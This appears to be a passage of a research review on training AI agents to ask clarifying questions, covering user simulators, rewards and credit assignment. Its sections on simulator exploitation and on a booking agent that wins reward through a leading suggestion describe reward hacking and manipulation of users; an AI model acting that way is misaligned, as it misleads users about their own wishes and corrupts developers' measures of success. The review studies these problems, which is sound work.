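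Some of the text games also test whether an algorithm can assign credit when success is partly outside the agent's control. A chess player is more likely to win if the opponent blunders, and the recorded maze runs are more likely to succeed if they start near the goal. The agent has to distinguish wins due to luck from wins due to good decisions. In conversations, the reward may also come long after the decision that helped earn it. A car dealer may mention an attractive feature and close the sale several turns later, and the algorithm has to give the remark some of the credit.

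Abdulhai and colleagues meant the simulated speakers to test algorithms, not to show that an agent could talk well with people. They also noted that even the best language models of 2023, which newer ones have long since replaced, rarely asked clarifying questions.

### How often current models ask

Left to themselves, newer models still ask little: those that Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested asked on fewer than 11% of vague requests.

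Models ask far more often when they must explicitly choose between asking and answering. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models this choice at every turn of 6,120 short simulated conversations. Each conversation opens with an ambiguous request, such as how to reach London, so the model should ask first. The models did so between 53% of the time (Llama-3.1-8B) and 89% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), with GPT-4.1 at 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 75%. The two studies used different models and requests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models can often tell that something is missing when they have to consider it, and that otherwise they usually just answer.

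The models' next step depended on the user's reply, and they sometimes asked too many questions and sometimes too few. When the simulated user refused to say more, the model should have answered with what it had, but Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again 85% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 64% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked again after 63% of precise replies, although some of these questions may have been reasonable, because nobody listed exactly what each request required. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B asked too little, answering 64% of users who had replied only vaguely.

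In Luo and colleagues' breakdown by turn, accuracy falls sharply after the first turn, and they conclude that models increasingly answer too early as a conversation gets longer. Their scoring may explain much of this fall. The breakdown seems to count a turn as correct only if the model made no earlier mistake, so scores would fall even if a model chose equally well at every turn. For all ten models, the second-turn figure in the breakdown is within one percentage point of the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the second-turn accuracy that they report separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.751 × 0.748 is 56.2%, and the breakdown gives 56.3%.

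### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Before training CollabLLM from Llama-3.1-8B, Wu and colleagues tried instructing the original model to ask more questions. The instruction helped a little, but the model also asked questions when it didn't need to. Training can teach a model which questions are worth asking, if there is some way to determine what each question leads to.

Zhang, Knox and Choi had already used simulated future turns for this purpose. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Several simulated users, each with a different interpretation of an ambiguous question, answer the same clarifying question. The method favors the clarifying question whose answers best help the model recover each user's interpretation. It evaluates one question and one answer at a time.

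CollabLLM applies the idea to any kind of reply and looks several turns ahead:

1. The model reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and drafts a reply.
2. A user simulator, which knows the user's goal, responds to the draft. The simulator and the model then continue the conversation for up to w further turns.
3. The program gives the resulting conversation the combined score described earlier, with the penalty for length capped at 1.
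4. It averages the scores over several simulated continuations. This average is the draft's reward.
5. Training makes replies with a high reward more likely.

In the booking example, the agent would earn about 0.86 as soon as it asked "Train or plane?" The reward no longer depends on a rater's guess about the user's reply, but it is only as accurate as the simulator.

Wu and colleagues trained several versions. One used PPO, and another used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message more likely relative to the other. In online DPO, the model being trained takes part in the simulations, so the scores reflect its current behaviour. A third version only imitated conversations that the program had built from the highest-scoring replies.

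The simulated user wanted a document resembling a particular article, a piece of working code, or the solution to a hard mathematics problem. The document score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the document's wording matches the original article.

| Model | Document score | Code that passes (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
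| Imitation of high-scoring replies | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO gave an average improvement of 18.5% over the better baseline. This figure is relative and the baselines are low, so the absolute gain was only between two and four points on each task. The model also wrote about 13% less text per conversation with the simulated users.

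Interactivity, as rated by another language model, rose much more, by a reported 46%. Part of that gain comes from the reward, which included a rating of engagement. The figure is also slightly too high because, for mathematics, it compares CollabLLM with the weaker of the two baselines. Comparing CollabLLM with the stronger baseline on every task gives an average of about 44%.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether looking ahead matters in document writing. They compared scoring the model's reply immediately, with no simulated continuation, with looking ahead one, two or three turns. The versions that looked ahead produced better documents with less text and more interaction, and longer windows generally helped. This supports the argument about next-turn reward more directly than the main results do, because the experiment changed only when the measures of success were applied.

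Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM by having 201 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, write documents with an anonymous assistant. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who worked with assistants trained in the usual way. The usual assistants tended to agree passively, while CollabLLM asked questions and made suggestions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from its suggestions rather than from information it drew out of the writers.

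### Asking with a limited number of questions

Pranav M R and colleagues isolated the effect of questions more cleanly. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into individual details, removed between 1 and 15 details from each description, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. After asking its questions, the assistant wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of the removed details that its description included.

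The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask as many questions as there were missing details. For each request, the program ran 32 conversations and trained the assistant on them with a form of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

On 78 new descriptions, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the missing details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, which they could only have guessed from the request. Nearly all of the trained assistant's advantage therefore came from the conversation, not from better guesses about what people want in a picture. It still recovered 69.1% of the details when simulated users stopped answering partway through.

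The assistant had learned what to ask, but it was less good at deciding when to stop. When Pranav M R and colleagues let it decide, and allowed up to twice as many questions, it asked fewer than before and recovered fewer details. The training setup probably explains this. During training, the assistant always continued until it had used its questions or the user had stopped answering, so its own decision to stop never affected the reward. There was also no penalty for asking more questions.

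The amount of effort can also vary when the number of questions is fixed. The trained assistant's questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained one's, and they drew longer answers. When the assistants could choose when to stop, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 points. After Pranav M R and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions and for the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions, an advantage of 6 to 17 points remained. That adjustment probably removes too much, since a good question often works by drawing out a fuller answer, but it suggests that much of the gain came from a longer exchange.

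They then ran a study with 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, the participant looked at a photo, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted. The generator then made the image. Everyone worked with both assistants without seeing the descriptions the assistants wrote.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
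|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the original after the questions, as measured by a model that represents text and images as vectors. The trained assistant's gains were about twice as large as the other assistant's. The two did not differ significantly when participants answered at most one question, which again suggests that the trained assistant's advantage came from the conversation.

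The effect on participants' burden was mixed, since they answered fewer questions and finished sooner but read and wrote more. Some of the time they saved may have been waiting time, because the trained assistant produced about half as many tokens per round, mostly by reasoning less before replying. Pranav M R and colleagues did not measure how tiring the questions felt. They suspect that participants stopped once they had said enough to get a good picture, but the longer questions may also have discouraged some.

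The participants could look at the photo whenever they liked, so the picture they wanted was clear and didn't change. Someone still deciding what they want would find the same questions harder and might answer them less reliably.

### Rewarding the question without the outcome

An agent can also learn to ask useful questions from a reward that doesn't depend on how the conversation ends. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. These conversations contain ambiguities that the agent can't resolve without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each question by criteria such as relevance, clarity and whether it would move the task forward. The reward was this rating plus a smaller amount for marking the agent's private reasoning and its question in the required format.

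In tests with a simulated customer, the share of completed tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A version trained only to imitate the synthetic conversations completed 28.8%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model without this training, completed 44.1%.

SpeakRL uses a next-turn reward, but it didn't discourage questions. The rater scores a question by criteria for questions, including whether a reply would help. Claude's predictions of how much asking would help seem to have been good enough in these conversations.

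Acikgoz and colleagues also trained a model on conversation outcomes, using DPO on pairs of conversations with the same goal. In one conversation of each pair, the agent asked and completed the task, and in the other it didn't ask and failed. This model completed 45.7% of tasks and SpeakRL completed 46.2%, a difference too small to show which method is better.

SpeakRL doesn't penalize needless questions, a weakness that a conversation-level reward with a penalty for each turn would avoid. Its format reward also gives only partial credit to an agent that reasons but doesn't ask. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that in other settings an agent could exploit this by asking long or repetitive questions. Their agent evidently did little of this in their tests, where conversations became shorter. But Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, rated the questions and played the customer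 in the tests, and the test tasks came from the same collection of dialogues as the training data. The agent may therefore have partly learned to ask questions that work well with Claude in particular.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

To gain from a question, an agent must notice that something is missing, ask for the right thing, and then use the reply. A model may learn one of these skills without the others. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) looked for the weakest skill in conversations about company accounts. In one conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales. The assistant asks which product, and the user says frozen kefir. The assistant must then find two figures in a table, $1,434,000 and $1,617,000, and calculate an increase of 12.76%.

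Su and Healey trained two small models to imitate such conversations, without any reinforcement learning. Before training, the models almost always answered at once.

| Result | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when the question is ambiguous, before training | 0.3% | 5% |
| Asks when the question is ambiguous, after training | 68% | 71% |
| Gives the right final answer, if it asked | 28% | 18% |
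| Gives the right answer to a clear question, if it answered directly | 38% | 36% |

The models quickly learned when to ask, but they usually still got the answer wrong. Su and Healey conclude that the main obstacle is interpreting the user's reply, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The simulated user replied "irrelevant" if the model asked about the wrong thing, so some of the failures after asking came from asking the wrong question. The models also got most of the questions wrong even when no clarification was needed, so much of the difficulty lay in reading tables and calculating.

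The percentages also give a rough estimate of what each improvement would bring. Llama asks for clarification on 68% of ambiguous questions and gets 28% of those right, so it answers 0.68 × 0.28, or about 19%, of all ambiguous questions correctly. If it always asked, with the same accuracy afterwards, it would reach 28%. If it asked as often as it does now but was then as accurate as it is on clear questions, it would reach 26%. Llama therefore loses about as much from failing to notice ambiguities as from being less accurate after it asks. Qwen would gain more from the second improvement, reaching 25% rather than the 18% it would reach with the first.

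In another experiment, Su and Healey gave a version of Llama short explanations, written by GPT-4o, of why the assistant should ask or answer at each turn. With these explanations, it asked for clarification on 96% of ambiguous questions, but it gave the right final answer after only 13% of its clarifying questions.

Su and Healey's models learned by imitation, so their results do not show that a reward for the final answer would leave the same gap. Such a reward depends on using the reply as well as asking for it. CollabLLM and the image assistant both trained on such a reward, and both produced better results. SpeakRL rewarded only the question, but its agent also completed more tasks. The agent must already have been able to use many of the replies it got, or better questions would not have helped. An agent that can't yet use replies may need to learn that first, as in the booking example.

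Larger and newer models also show a gap between handling a vague request and fulfilling it. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on requests that leave out necessary details. One user asks when the "big game" is, and the model must find out which sport, team and month the user means before searching for the date. The model must then handle two follow-up requests. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, fulfilling 74.7% of the opening requests, but it fulfilled all three in only 39.8% of conversations.

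GPT-5.4-mini had the second-highest rating for adaptability, which covers how well a model deals with missing details, clarifications and corrections. Yet it fulfilled only 57.6% of the opening requests, the lowest share of the nine models, and used the search tools and databases the least. The ratings came from another language model and agreed only moderately with human judgments, so small differences mean little. This difference is large, however, and suggests that GPT-5.4-mini often handled the conversation well but then failed to find what the user had asked for.

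## How the training partner shapes what is learned

Most of the agents described so far trained with a language model playing the user. An agent learns whatever earns reward with its training partner, whether that depends on habits the simulator shares with real people or on habits only the simulator has.

Suppose a simulated customer in the booking example states its wish whenever the agent asks anything. "Anything I should know about your trip?" and "Train or plane?" then both earn 0.9, so training doesn't favour either wording. An agent that learns to ask the vague question earns 0.9 in training but only 0.58 with real users, slightly less than it would earn by guessing.

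A simulator that volunteers everything teaches the agent not to ask questions. If the customer names the ticket in the opening message, the agent should book it at once, because asking only lowers the reward. The agent can learn the value of asking only from conversations where the opening message leaves out which ticket the customer wants. If one conversation in twenty is like this, comparing asking with guessing takes about 340 conversations with each approach instead of 17. If none are, the agent never learns the value of asking, and with real users it may book the train without checking what they want.

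The training partner's patience also matters. If a simulated user never minds being asked, and the reward includes no penalty for questions, the agent will learn to ask even the returning customer who wants the train 95% of the time.

### 31 simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far simulators differ from people. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline or shop customers, following company rules and changing records in a database. A language model usually plays the customer from written instructions. Zhou and colleagues gave the same instructions to 451 people recruited online, who talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

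They measured about twenty features of the customers' messages, such as how often a message is very short, and scored the similarity on each feature as

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the model's value and H is the people's. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of about 7. The features cover style, the amount of information given, clarification and reactions to errors. An overall index from 0 to 100 averages these four groups with two other measures: whether the agent succeeds about as often as it does with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and whether the simulator rates the agent as people do.

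People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the groups with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more like people.

The simulators were too cooperative. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant playing the customer identified himself with "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave other details only when the agent asked, and took eight turns. In the same role, GPT-4o gave its details in complete sentences, explained that it didn't remember its order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. GPT-4o was also more than twice as likely as people to propose an alternative, while people were more likely to complain.

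The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Customers who hold back information or answer in fragments make the agent's work harder, but part of this gap may come from participants forgetting instructions for the roles they were acting, which could leave the database wrong even when the agent made no mistake. The agent succeeded less often with four simulators specially trained to resemble users than with people, and Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute this to those simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. The researchers screened out badly acted conversations, but the screening was imperfect. Participants also judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successes. The general-purpose simulators probably make the tasks easier, but the 14-point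 gap is not a precise measure of how much.

Simulated users also give higher ratings than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human service representative 55% of the scale higher than people did, and its overall performance 18% higher. An agent rewarded with such ratings would learn to meet a lower standard than people set.

### Changing only the simulator

An unrealistic simulator might still train a good assistant if its faults don't affect what the assistant needs to learn. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one assistant with different simulators and comparing the results with real people.

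Every assistant began as the same 3B model and trained with GRPO on conversations of up to five exchanges. The same two judge models scored each finished conversation. The user simulators all began as the same 14B model. In the simplest version, researchers prompted this model to act as a user with a given goal. In another, they also gave it a persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. For the fitted version, they trained the model to predict what people had written in WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024.

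In the human study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each participant compared replies from two unlabelled assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants. "Untrained" in the table means the model before this round of training.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first | 95% interval |
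|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the role-playing model raised the training reward considerably but brought no detectable benefit to people. Since only the simulator varied, the better results with the fitted simulator are good evidence that the choice of training partner matters.

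The study is weaker evidence about drawing out information. After each choice, the conversation continued from the reply the participant preferred, so neither assistant carried a whole conversation alone. The study measured which reply people liked better at each point, rather than which assistant would have learned more from them over five turns. Participants often described the better assistant as personal and attentive to context, but it may not have asked better questions.

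Training with a role-playing simulator can transfer to people. CollabLLM was trained with one, and people were more satisfied with it than with conventionally trained assistants. That project used a larger model and a different reward, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. In these tests, each assistant conducted the whole conversation, and judges gave scores from 0 to 100.

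| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to newer conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained by role-play improved by 20 points with its own training partner but by only 12 with the fitted simulators. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator did best in every comparison, even with role-playing users it had not encountered in training.

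This test is much cheaper than a human study, and it gave the right ranking. But the assistant trained by role-play still appeared to gain 12 points with the fitted simulators, while people saw no improvement. This is possibly because the same judges provided both the scores and the training reward, so an assistant that had learned what these judges score highly would keep some of its advantage with any simulated user.

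The difference also grew with conversation length. When the fitted simulator played the user, every assistant examined scored lower in longer conversations, but scores fell faster for one trained by role-play. Suh and colleagues compare this to a problem in imitation learning. A slightly unsuitable reply leads to a situation the assistant hasn't practised, where its next reply is likely to be worse.

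### When part of the reply is lost

If simulators say too much, developers could make them say less. Asking a simulator to be vague also changes its personality and perhaps its goals, however, so *Not Every User Says It All* uses a cleaner method. *Not Every User Says It All* leaves the simulator alone and removes parts of its replies before they reach the agent:

1. The simulated user writes a full reply.
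2. A program splits the reply into sentences and replaces each one with the word "inaudible" with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.4. It never touches the opening message.
3. The agent reads what remains. The simulator continues to see its own full reply, so, like a person on a bad telephone line, it doesn't know what the agent missed.

For example, a customer returning a water bottle might give an order number in the second of three sentences. If the program masks that sentence, the agent has to ask for the number again or find it some other way.

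The researchers trained some agents with full replies and others with masked replies, then tested every agent under every condition. They used shop tasks from τ²-bench (a successor of τ-bench) and booking tasks from the ToolWOZ benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a 4B model completed.

| Replies during training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
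|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Full | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% masked | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Masking lowered every agent's success, and training with masked replies did not reliably help, even when the training mixed different amounts of masking or increased it gradually. The best result on masked ToolWOZ tasks was 77.1%, 2.5 points higher than the agent trained with full replies, but three training runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points.

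The booking example suggests one reason. If 40% of replies are lost, the chance that "Train or plane?" gets a usable answer falls from 0.9 to 0.54. Asking still earns more than guessing, 0.716 against 0.6, so the best policy doesn't change. But the agent gets a weaker training signal, because the difference has shrunk from 0.26 to 0.116 and individual conversations have become noisier. Detecting the difference now takes about 116 conversations of each kind instead of 17.

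Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On ToolWOZ, the agents received an added prompt with a warning that the customer's reply might be incomplete and an instruction to ask the customer to repeat it. With this prompt, they asked five times as often after a masked reply. With 40% masking, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the agent trained with full replies, but both changes were within the noise.

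Further tests showed that the timing of the question mattered. The researchers tried several continuations from each of 150 moments in conversations where a useful detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the original reply raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Making the agent ask once for a repeat raised it by 4.5 points, while making it ask after every masked reply raised it by only 1.3. A later audit found that the lost booking details were labelled correctly in only 105 of the 150 cases. In those cases, asking once raised the average reward by 3.0 points out of a possible 11.8. One well-timed question therefore helps modestly, and the agent must work out when to ask it.

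The 4B agents were bad at identifying which booking details the customer had not yet given. When the researchers asked them to list these, the agents named 62% to 65% of the details marked as missing, but also more than half of those they had already received. An agent told exactly which details were missing gained only 1.5 points, so the agents also had trouble acting on that knowledge.

The agents picked up habits from their partners. When masking hid a customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained 4B model asked again 74% of the time, while the agent trained with full replies went ahead without confirmation 78% of the time. The reward checked only the final database, and skipping confirmation with a cooperative customer seldom lowers that reward. The agent trained with 40% masking learned to get customers to repeat themselves. In tests with full replies, its customers produced 28.7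 sentences per conversation, compared with 19.1 for the agent trained with full replies, in no more turns. This repetition helps when parts of replies are lost but wastes time when replies arrive in full.

### Comparing turns in the same situation

Part of the difficulty is deciding which turns deserve credit. When a conversation fails after a lost reply, GRPO's equal credit discourages a sensible question as much as the careless booking that followed. The method that *Not Every User Says It All* proposes, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), compares turns taken in similar situations instead:

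1. Before each action, the agent writes a private note of what the task needs, what the user has not yet supplied, and what recent searches or bookings returned.
2. A program reduces the note to a short label. For ToolWOZ, the label contains the current task, which details are known and how the last tool call turned out. It leaves out the details themselves, so a conversation about Tuesday can match one about Friday.
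3. Training groups turns that have the same label and come from attempts at the same task. It uses a group only if at least three of the eight parallel conversations reached that situation.
4. Each turn gets a value of 0.95ᵏ if the conversation succeeds k turns later and 0 if it fails.
5. The program subtracts the group's average value and divides by the spread of final rewards for the task. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO credit.

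Suppose three conversations reach the point where the agent has found a restaurant but doesn't know the day. In two of them, the agent asks for the day and succeeds three and five turns later, so the questions have values of 0.857 and 0.774. In the third, it books without asking and fails, for a value of 0. The average is 0.544. If half of the eight conversations succeeded, the spread is 0.5 and the ordinary credit is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Each action's total credit is the ordinary credit plus the difference between its value and the average, divided by the spread. The two questions therefore receive 1.63 and 1.46, and the booking receives −2.09. The comparison doesn't penalize the agent for having lost track of the day, because it had done so in all three conversations.

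The table shows the success rates of a 2B model on ToolWOZ after training with 40% masking. Some versions were first trained to imitate 33 of the model's own successful conversations.

| Training method | Full replies | 40% masked |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.7 | 72.0 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 70.5 | 62.5 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with notes but no grouping | 69.0 | 60.1 |
| STAGPO | 74.8 | 67.1 |
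| Imitation, then STAGPO | 84.1 | 76.8 |

Writing notes did not help by itself, so the gain comes from grouping. STAGPO also needs the initial imitation, apparently because the notes must be consistent enough to match. After imitation, the share of turns that fell into a group rose from 30% to 48% during training, but without it the share fell from 24% to 19%. Imitation made GRPO worse, so the fairest comparison is probably with the best GRPO version, which STAGPO beat by 4.8 points.

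With STAGPO, the choice of training partner mattered less than one might expect. A 2B agent trained with full replies completed 72.9% of masked tasks, compared with 76.8% for one trained with masked replies. For the 4B model, the figures were 80.8% and 81.5%, from single runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from better credit assignment. STAGPO also scored highest on τ²-bench with masked replies, but the comparison is less clear because it received an additional reward there for partly correct work.

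Masking also leaves a visible gap in the text. An agent that has learned to respond to the word "inaudible" might miss an unmarked omission, such as when a real user forgets to mention a date.

### Exploiting a simulator

The agents discussed so far drew reasonable conclusions from unrepresentative partners. An agent can also discover phrases that work only because of a quirk in the simulator, for instance a wording that makes the simulator reveal more of its instructions than a customer would. The agent's reward can then keep rising during training while the agent becomes less useful to anyone else.

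A predictable simulator is easier for an agent to exploit with a trick. Language models sample each token from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. At temperature T, a token with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 at T = 0.1. A trick that works slightly more often than not at T = 1 can therefore work nearly every time at a low temperature.

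In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32B customer-service agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, setting the user's temperature to either 0.1 or 1.0. The reward depended on the state of a database, so the agent couldn't earn it merely by impressing a judge. The agent learned faster and reached a higher training reward when the simulated user's temperature was 0.1.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the user. On shop tasks, the agent trained at low temperature improved until about step 600 or 700 and then declined sharply, although its performance stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user. The agent trained at the higher temperature had earned less reward in training, but with GPT-4.1 it held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the other agent.

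Performance with GPT-4.1 improved before it declined, so further training seems to have replaced skills that worked with both partners with habits that suited only one. If the agent had merely learned too little from the low-temperature simulator, its performance with GPT-4.1 should have levelled off. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they don't identify any. They also report the results as curves, without saying how much repeated runs would vary.

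Agents don't always specialise in this way. *Not Every User Says It All* reports an exploratory study in which agents trained with either a 20B or a 120B simulator. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outperformed the other when paired with the simulator it had trained with. After eight, this advantage had disappeared, and all the differences were within the noise.

A database check limits exploitation because the agent still has to complete the task. If the reward is the simulated user's rating, the agent can instead raise that rating by swaying the user's opinion, as later experiments on influence show.

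### Making simulators more like people

Raising the simulator's temperature is the easiest remedy, though Zeng and colleagues regard it as only a first step. It makes the simulator less predictable, but a model that gives polite and forthcoming replies may keep doing so in more varied words.

Personas vary the training partner's behaviour, with mixed results. Suh and colleagues compared their assistants on WildBench, a set of real user requests to chatbots, using different judges from those in training. The assistant trained with plain role-play beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the one trained with personas and 68.4% for the one trained with the fitted simulator. The fitted simulator may have had an advantage because its training data came from the same source as WildBench, though from separate conversations.

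A persona prompt can also make a model overdo a behavior. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration, as they had found people do. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer even though the prompt asked for frustration. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. These results show that correcting one habit can disturb others, although this was one prompt for one model and a better prompt might succeed.

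Fitting a simulator to human conversations is the remedy with the strongest evidence, because it produced the 58% win rate with real people. In Suh and colleagues' WildBench tests, enlarging the fitted simulator from 14B to 32B parameters also raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it, measured against the untrained assistant, from 68.4% to 75.0%. Enlarging role-playing simulators brought no significant gain, perhaps because larger models write more fluently without behaving more like people.

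The comparison by Zhou and colleagues seems to show the opposite. UserLM-8B, an earlier model whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed, scored only 62.0 on their index, well below DeepSeek-V3.1, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The tasks probably explain the difference. Unlike someone who wants help with a blog post, a τ-bench customer must keep to a detailed brief about orders and reservations, which a small model trained on ordinary chat may be unable to do. A simulator trained on one kind of conversation may therefore be a poor partner for another.

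*MIMESIS*, from researchers at Meta, tries to combine human data with the ability to follow a task. Its 9B simulator learns first to predict what users wrote, then from people's accounts of why they sent each message and how they reacted to the answer. Finally, it is trained with reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks. One of these covers 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as changing requirements midway or not answering a clarifying question, and the reward also depends on whether the behaviours seem natural, come at a suitable moment and fit the task.

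One user simulator improved on Claude Opus 5 by 3.6 points on Turing distance, a measure that is lower for simulators that are closer to people. Agents trained with this simulator also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users. This supports the claim that a more realistic partner teaches more general skills, but all nine test users were language models.

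The researchers also compared how hard different simulators make τ-bench. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when leading commercial models played the user. They report a success rate of 63.6% with people. With simulators trained for the role, the agent's success rate came within about 10 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues report the same 63.6% for an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same human conversations, some of the gap may exist because the newer agent is better, rather than because simulated users are easier. Matching the human success rate is also weak evidence by itself that a simulator is realistic, since a simulator that forgets its instructions will lower the agent's success rate too.

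Researchers could also train a simulator directly against a classifier trained to distinguish its messages from human ones. Suh and colleagues mention a method of this kind, generative adversarial imitation learning, but leave it for future work. It is unknown whether this would produce better assistants, and a simulator could pass such a test by copying how people write but not what they choose to disclose.

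Even a simulator that matches recorded conversations perfectly may become unrealistic during training. The WildChat users were replying to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As an agent learns new ways of speaking, it produces messages unlike any in those records, and the simulator has to extrapolate how people would respond. Training then favours messages whose simulated replies earn more reward than real replies would. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from real ones and keeping them short, or retraining the simulator as the agent changes. Retraining on fresh human conversations would address the problem most directly, but simulators were meant to avoid the need to collect them.

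## The difference between eliciting and influencing

If a simulated customer behaved exactly like a real one, an agent could talk it into things as well as learn from it. Realistic training partners help an agent acquire skills that work on people, including changing what a customer wants.

### A leading suggestion

Suppose that instead of guessing or asking, the booking agent can say, "Most people take the train, and the views are lovely. Shall I book it?" A yes completes the booking, so the suggestion takes no extra turn and avoids the 0.1 penalty. Everyone who wants the train accepts. A share s of those who want the flight accept too, and the rest leave without a ticket.

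If every accepted booking earns 1, the suggestion earns 0.6 + 0.4s on average. The question "Train or plane?" still earns 0.86, provided users who hear no suggestion accept only the ticket they wanted. The suggestion therefore earns more whenever s is above 0.65. The table uses s = 0.8.

| What the agent does | Reward if acceptance counts | Reward if the original wish counts | Users who get the ticket they first wanted |
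|---|---|---|---|
| Books the train | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Asks "Train or plane?" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 96% |
| Suggests the train | 0.92 | 0.6 | 60% |

When acceptance is rewarded, training makes the suggestion more likely because 0.92 is more than 0.86, regardless of why the users said yes.

In a second hypothetical town, 92% of travellers want the train and nobody changes their mind. The same suggestion gets 92 acceptances out of 100 there without influencing anyone. A log of suggestions and replies would look the same in both towns, and the agent would earn the same reward for acceptance. A developer could tell the towns apart by having the agent ask a random sample of customers a neutral question. In the first town 40% of the usable answers would be "plane", and in the second only 8%.

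### What counts as influence

An agent steers a conversation when it chooses words for their effect on what the other speaker says or does next. Steering is elicitation if it brings out what the person already knows or wants, and influence if it changes what the person believes, wants or approves of.

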